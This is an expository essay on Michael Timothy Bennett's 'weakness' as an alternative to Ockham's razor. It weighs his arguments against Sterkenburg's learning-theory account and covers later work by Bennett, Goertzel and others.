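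Finally, a vocabulary built for particular goals might give short forms to whatever its users need most often, whether or not it is weak. Bennett says that abstraction layers are biased towards particular goals. The likely reply is that an organism with a changing life most often needs versatile policies, so the policies it uses most are also weak. The explanation would then depend on how much the organism's environment changes.

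### A rival explanation

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity on quite different grounds. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* extends an argument Sterkenburg published in 2025. Like Bennett, Sterkenburg accepts that the length of an individual hypothesis depends on the language it is written in, so the argument concerns the simplicity of the whole class of hypotheses from which a learner picks one.

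A class of hypotheses is simple in this sense if it can fit few patterns. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class can match every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. Translating the hypotheses into another language doesn't change this number. A class can also have a high VC dimension even if its hypotheses are short to write down. Sine curves with a single adjustable number have an infinite VC dimension, because any number of points can be chosen so that each possible labelling is matched by some sine curve.

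Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a finite VC dimension is exactly what a learner needs for a certain guarantee. With high probability, every hypothesis in the class will have nearly the same error rate on new cases as on the examples. For a class of VC dimension d and m examples, the difference is at most about

c √((d − log δ) / m)

where c is a constant and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A simpler class has a smaller d, so it needs fewer examples for the same guarantee. Sterkenburg's argument is that anyone who wants the guarantee has a reason to keep the class simple, whether or not the world is simple. The guarantee does assume that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source.

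A very simple class may contain no good hypothesis, so the 2026 paper also considers rich classes. The learner divides a rich class into a series of subclasses in advance, and accepts a hypothesis from a more complex subclass only if its better fit to the examples outweighs a penalty. Sterkenburg argues that this helps a lot if an early, simple subclass contains a good hypothesis, and does little harm otherwise. In an example with a hundred nested subclasses, the bound on error is about half what it was for the undivided class if the best hypothesis lies in the 25th subclass, and only slightly larger if it lies in the last. The fit to the examples gives the learner some indication of which case applies.

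Short hypotheses may also do well because any language has fewer short descriptions than long ones. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes that the class of hypotheses up to a given length grows with that length, which may partly explain why simplicity in the everyday sense often goes with a low VC dimension. If a learner fixes the language before seeing the data, and one of the few short hypotheses fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. This reasoning does not require the short hypothesis to be weak.

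It even applies to Bennett's agents. An agent with a vocabulary of N programs has at most 2ᴺ policies, so the VC dimension of its policy class is at most N. Pressure to keep vocabularies small would therefore make an agent's success on past cases a more reliable guide to its success on new ones, even if its short policies were strong.

Sterkenburg's account leaves room for Bennett's, because it explains why we can trust a short hypothesis that fits, but not why short hypotheses fit so often. They can do so only if the language suits the subject, and Bennett offers a reason why it might. The idea that evolution helps to explain Ockham's razor is older than Bennett's paper. Sterkenburg cites a 2001 textbook by Richard Duda and colleagues, which suggests that we tend to ignore problems where the razor fails.

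Sterkenburg's argument also has trouble with modern neural networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, which Sterkenburg wrote with Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn, discusses a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave images random labels. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, so their class of hypotheses is far from simple. Yet the same networks generalised well when trained on the real labels. Many researchers respond that training favours simple networks among those that fit, but the three philosophers know of no theorem connecting an individual network's simplicity to generalisation. Bennett's explanation could fill this gap if networks give weak functions simple forms. In 2023 Bennett described choosing a network's architecture as choosing a vocabulary, but did not show that such vocabularies favour weak functions.

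### What would tell the explanations apart?

An experiment could keep the hypotheses and data fixed and change only which hypotheses get short forms. Before seeing the data, the experimenter would assign short forms to weak hypotheses in some languages and to strong ones in others, keeping the number of hypotheses of each length the same. The experimenter would then compare how hypotheses that fit the examples perform on new cases.

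If Bennett is right, short hypotheses should have an advantage only in languages where they are weak, and among hypotheses of equal length the weaker ones should do better. If short hypotheses succeed because there are few of them, those that fit enough examples should do well on new cases whether or not they are weak in that language. Testing these predictions would be most informative with few examples, where the guarantee from learning theory is loose and Bennett expects weakness to matter most. The 2023 arithmetic experiment compared weakness with length, but in only one language.

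A simulation could test the evolutionary part of Bennett's account. Bennett says in the thesis that weak constraints can take complex forms in a stable environment. In the simulation, one population of agents would face changing tasks and another would face the same tasks throughout, with the same limit on vocabulary size. Bennett's account implies that short forms for weak policies should become more common in the first population. If they become equally common in both, economy would be a better explanation than selection for adaptability.

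## What have Bennett and other theorists made of the argument since?

Bennett's latest restatement is *The Wrong Razor*, a conference paper from April 2026, revised in June. The 2024 paper compared the lengths of individual policies, while the new one concerns a learner's prior, the probabilities the learner gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Bennett's central claim is that on any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each one a positive probability is within a factor of two of an Ockham prior for some code.

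### Almost any prior can be an Ockham prior

An Ockham prior gives a hypothesis the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its codeword in bits. The code has to be prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. By Kraft's inequality, a standard result of information theory, a prefix-free code with given lengths exists exactly when the weights 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1. Bennett's claim follows in three steps:

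1. Take a hypothesis with probability p and give it a codeword of length log₂(1/p), rounded up to a whole number of bits.
2. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so the weight 2^(−ℓ) is at most p and more than p/2.
3. The probabilities add up to 1, so the weights add up to at most 1, and Kraft's inequality permits the code.

Suppose one person gives the strong policy {z} from the five-state example a probability of 0.9 and the weak policy {j, k} a probability of 0.1. Their codewords are then 1 bit and 4 bits long, with weights of 1/2 and 1/16. The resulting odds of 8 to 1 are close to the original 9 to 1, and new evidence multiplies both by the same factor. Someone with the opposite prior can swap the two codewords. Each person can then correctly claim to prefer the policy that is simpler in their own code.

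This argument is better than the one from 2024. Proposition 1 needed an agent with every possible program and measured length by counting programs. The new result covers any finite set of hypotheses and measures length in bits, and its proof works.

The underlying point is older, though. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a known limitation of Solomonoff induction, which is that someone could choose the programming language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. It also describes a possible remedy from Ebtekar and colleagues, who favour programs that are short for a reasoner with access to all existing information. This resembles Rathmanner and Hutter's advice to count earlier knowledge as part of the data. The remedy makes the choice of language less arbitrary for a well-informed reasoner, but two reasoners who know different things may still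 disagree about what is simple.

A defender of Ockham's razor can object that Bennett starts with a prior and builds a code to match, whereas someone applying the razor fixes a language first and then prefers what is short in it. This objection is fair against anyone who concludes that the razor is empty, because someone who has already fixed a language can't use it to justify every prior. But they still need a reason to trust that language, and codeword lengths don't provide one. The theorem also doesn't affect the argument from learning theory, because that argument works for any code fixed before the data arrive.

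### What would replace AIXI?

Bennett wants a standard of intelligence that stays the same however an agent encodes its hypotheses. He proposes weakness, which *The Wrong Razor* describes as how many further commitments remain compatible with a correct policy, given the agent's body. The ideal agent would maximise weakness. Bennett calls this agent BAGI if its body is fixed and UNAGI if its body can also be chosen.

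Bennett's thesis contains an earlier version of this ideal. He defines the "utility of intelligence" for a task as the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. The best agent has the vocabulary with the highest utility for its task and follows the weakest correct policy that this vocabulary can express.

If we count states in the five-state example, the vocabulary i, j, k, z has a utility of 2, because {j, k} allows three states, one of which is correct. A vocabulary with only i and z has a utility of 0, because its correct policies allow only state 1. An agent with the second vocabulary gains nothing from preferring weakness, since it has no weaker policy to choose.

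Re-encoding a policy cannot change what it allows, so its weakness stays the same. But weakness does depend on the body, which determines which further commitments are possible. BAGI is therefore relative to a body, much as AIXI is relative to a machine. UNAGI would remove this dependence by comparing bodies as well, but Bennett acknowledged in the 2025 survey of artificial general intelligence that there are infinitely many possible embodiments and that searching them is a matter of trial and error.

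*The Wrong Razor* also extends weakness to continuous quantities, where counting fails, by using a measure of size, μ. This addresses a gap in the 2024 argument, which could not rank policies that allow infinitely many states. Bennett reports that the result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. However, someone still has to choose μ, and a different μ can change the ranking.

### A new assumption about tasks

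The 2023 theorem assumed that all tasks are equally likely. The new paper assumes "exchangeable unseen requirements" instead. Requirements are exchangeable if the probability of a set of them depends only on how many it contains, not on which ones.

It is easy to see why this could favour weakness. Suppose that n further outputs are possible, that a policy allows m of them, and that the agent will turn out to need k. If the policy succeeds whenever it allows all k, its probability of success is

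C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This never falls as m rises, so the weakest policy is always at least as good as any other. In the five-state example, suppose the agent will need one of the two unseen states, 4 and 5. The policy {j, k} is certain to succeed and {z} is certain to fail. A policy that allows just one of the two has an even chance.

This reasoning is valid and does not need every task to be equally likely. But it depends heavily on defining a requirement as something a policy must allow, with no penalty for allowing too much. Exchangeability alone would not be enough under Bennett's strict definition of correctness. If unseen outputs are each independently correct with the same low probability, they are exchangeable, yet the weakest policy is the worst choice.

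The new assumption suits tasks in which the main danger is losing an option. A door lock is different, because a lock that opens for every key will meet any future need to let someone in, but most owners also want it to keep people out.

Bennett also gives a formula for an agent with a fixed way of representing the world. The best policy available to it generalises with probability e^(−K), where K is a "weighted forgetting cost", not Kolmogorov complexity. An exponential like this arises when each option that a policy rules out has an independent chance of being needed. The chances of not needing them multiply, so their contributions to K add. For example, the policy {z} rules out states 4 and 5. If the agent needs each of them with probability one half, {z} succeeds with probability 1/4, as in the 2023 proof.

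### The argument in Bennett's wider work

In his thesis, Bennett uses the argument about complexity to support a theory of life and consciousness. He treats everything as a stack of abstraction layers, in which hardware interprets software, physics interprets hardware, and there may be no lowest layer. He argues that a system can adapt well at a high layer only if the layers below can adapt too, and calls this the Law of the Stack. On this account, living things adapt better than current AI because their cells and organs also adapt, whereas AI systems adapt only from the top down.

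Weakness then explains which objects an organism perceives. An organism that feels attraction and repulsion learns policies that pick out the causes of those feelings, and the weaker policies cover the causes it meets more often. Bennett builds an account of the self, and then of conscious experience, on these policies. A reader can accept that simplicity depends on language and still reject all of this. The thesis depends more heavily on the argument about weakness, because it uses weakness to explain why organisms learn the objects they do. If preferring weak policies does not make a system adapt better, that explanation fails.

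Bennett also writes that the results challenge the foundations of simplicity-based AI "and by extension information theory and thermodynamics". The claim about information theory is hard to reconcile with *The Wrong Razor*, whose central result applies information theory.

The 2025 survey gives weakness a more modest place. Bennett sorts the guiding principles of AI research by what they maximise:

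| Bennett's name | What it maximises | Principle behind it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-maxing | Computing power, data and model size | Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods win when given more resources | GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 |
| Simp-maxing | Simplicity of form | Ockham's razor | AIXI, minimum description length |
| W-maxing | Weakness of constraints on what a system does | Bennett's razor | Soft robots, self-organising nanoparticles |

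Bennett points out that a system can use both simp-maxing and w-maxing, and expects a general intelligence to combine several approaches. The examples of w-maxing are early-stage machines that leave much of the control to their parts. This is a looser notion of weakness than the size of a policy's extension, and Bennett does not measure how weak the machines' policies are.

### Goertzel's version of weakness

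Ben Goertzel, the lead author of a design for general AI called Hyperon, has adapted the idea. In an unpublished manuscript from 2024, Goertzel presents "quantale weakness" as a generalised form of Ockham's razor. A quantale is an ordered system of values with one operation for combining two values and another for pooling many. The definition also appears in a paper about the difficulty of finding the next prime number, by Goertzel and Lauritzen (2026), in *Prime Successor Irreducibility*. They represent a hypothesis by the set H of all pairs of cases that it fails to distinguish. Each case u has a weight μ(u), and the weakness of the hypothesis is

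w(H) = ⊕ μ(u) ⊗ μ(v), taken over all pairs (u, v) in H

where ⊗ combines the weights of a pair and ⊕ pools the results. If the weights are probabilities, ⊗ is multiplication and ⊕ is addition, four equally likely cases give a simple example:

- A hypothesis that sorts the cases into two groups of two leaves 8 pairs undistinguished (counting order, and each case with itself), so its weakness is 8 × 1/16 = 1/2.
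- A hypothesis that tells all four apart leaves only the 4 pairs of a case with itself, so its weakness is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4.

Weakness is then the probability that two random draws land in the same group. Goertzel and Lauritzen use it to study the gaps between primes. They prove that, as X grows, two primes picked at random between X and 2X become ever less likely to be followed by equal gaps. The example does not quite fit their general definition, which requires ⊕ to return the least upper bound of the values. For these numbers that is the largest value, not the sum, so both hypotheses would score 1/16.

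Goertzel and Lauritzen call a weaker hypothesis "simpler or more general in the Occam's Razor sense", whereas Bennett (2023) introduced weakness as an alternative "unrelated to description length". Most of this disagreement is about words. Goertzel and Lauritzen call a hypothesis simple when it commits to little, which is what Bennett calls weak, and both sides prefer such hypotheses. *The Wrong Razor* implies that some code gives weak hypotheses short codewords. Bennett's point is that other codes give them long ones, so it matters whether "simple" means "commits to little" or "short in the language we happen to use". Goertzel and Lauritzen blur this distinction when they also relate weakness to description length.

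Quantale weakness and Bennett's weakness also differ in substance, because a policy can rule out two cases without distinguishing between them. In the five-state example, {j, k} allows three states and excludes two, so it treats 9 + 4 = 13 ordered pairs of states alike. The policy {z} allows one state and excludes four, which gives 1 + 16 = 17. By this count {z} is weaker, whereas Bennett ranks {j, k} as weaker. Counting only pairs of allowed states gives 9 for {j, k} and 1 for {z}, which agrees with Bennett's ranking. Whether quantale weakness generalises Bennett's idea therefore depends on how one turns a policy into a set of pairs.

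Goertzel (2026), in *A Quantale-Weakness Route to P ≠ NP*, also uses the idea in a proposed proof that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. Neither this proof nor the work on primes tests whether a learner that prefers weak hypotheses generalises better.

### Published responses

Published criticism of Bennett's argument is scarce. AIXI's defenders do not appear to have answered it in print, although the thesis lists Marcus Hutter among thirteen people who advised Bennett at the Australian National University. Bennett recalls that reactions to the results at conferences "have varied wildly". He discussed his views on intelligence and consciousness for more than an hour in Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Michael Timothy Bennett* (2025).

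The thesis also quotes its two anonymous examiners, one of whom calls the work a "foundational advance" in understanding how learners choose between hypotheses. They accepted it without corrections, even though it repeats the faulty example in which Bennett overlooks the policy {j}, so their praise is weak evidence that anyone checked the proofs line by line. Nora Belrose's correction, which led Bennett to revise the main proof, is better evidence of close reading.

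The most direct response is Gabriel Simmons's *Comment on Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), which concerns a difficulty with tasks that sort things into several classes. Suppose an agent has to label pictures of cats and dogs, and its vocabulary has one program for each kind of picture and one for each label. Every correct output must contain all of the policy's programs. The correct output for a cat contains "the picture shows a cat" and "the label is cat", while the one for a dog contains the other two programs. These two outputs share no programs, so the only policy that allows both is the empty one. The empty policy also allows the wrong labels, so the agent has no correct policy, whatever its weakness.

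Bennett replies in the thesis that one can add a program that tells the classes apart, a remedy he credits to Simmons. Here, "the label matches the picture" would work, but that is the rule the agent was trying to learn. An agent whose language had "or", like the one in the 2023 arithmetic experiment, could build the rule from the original four programs. With just "and", the agent can learn the task only if its vocabulary already contains suitable programs.
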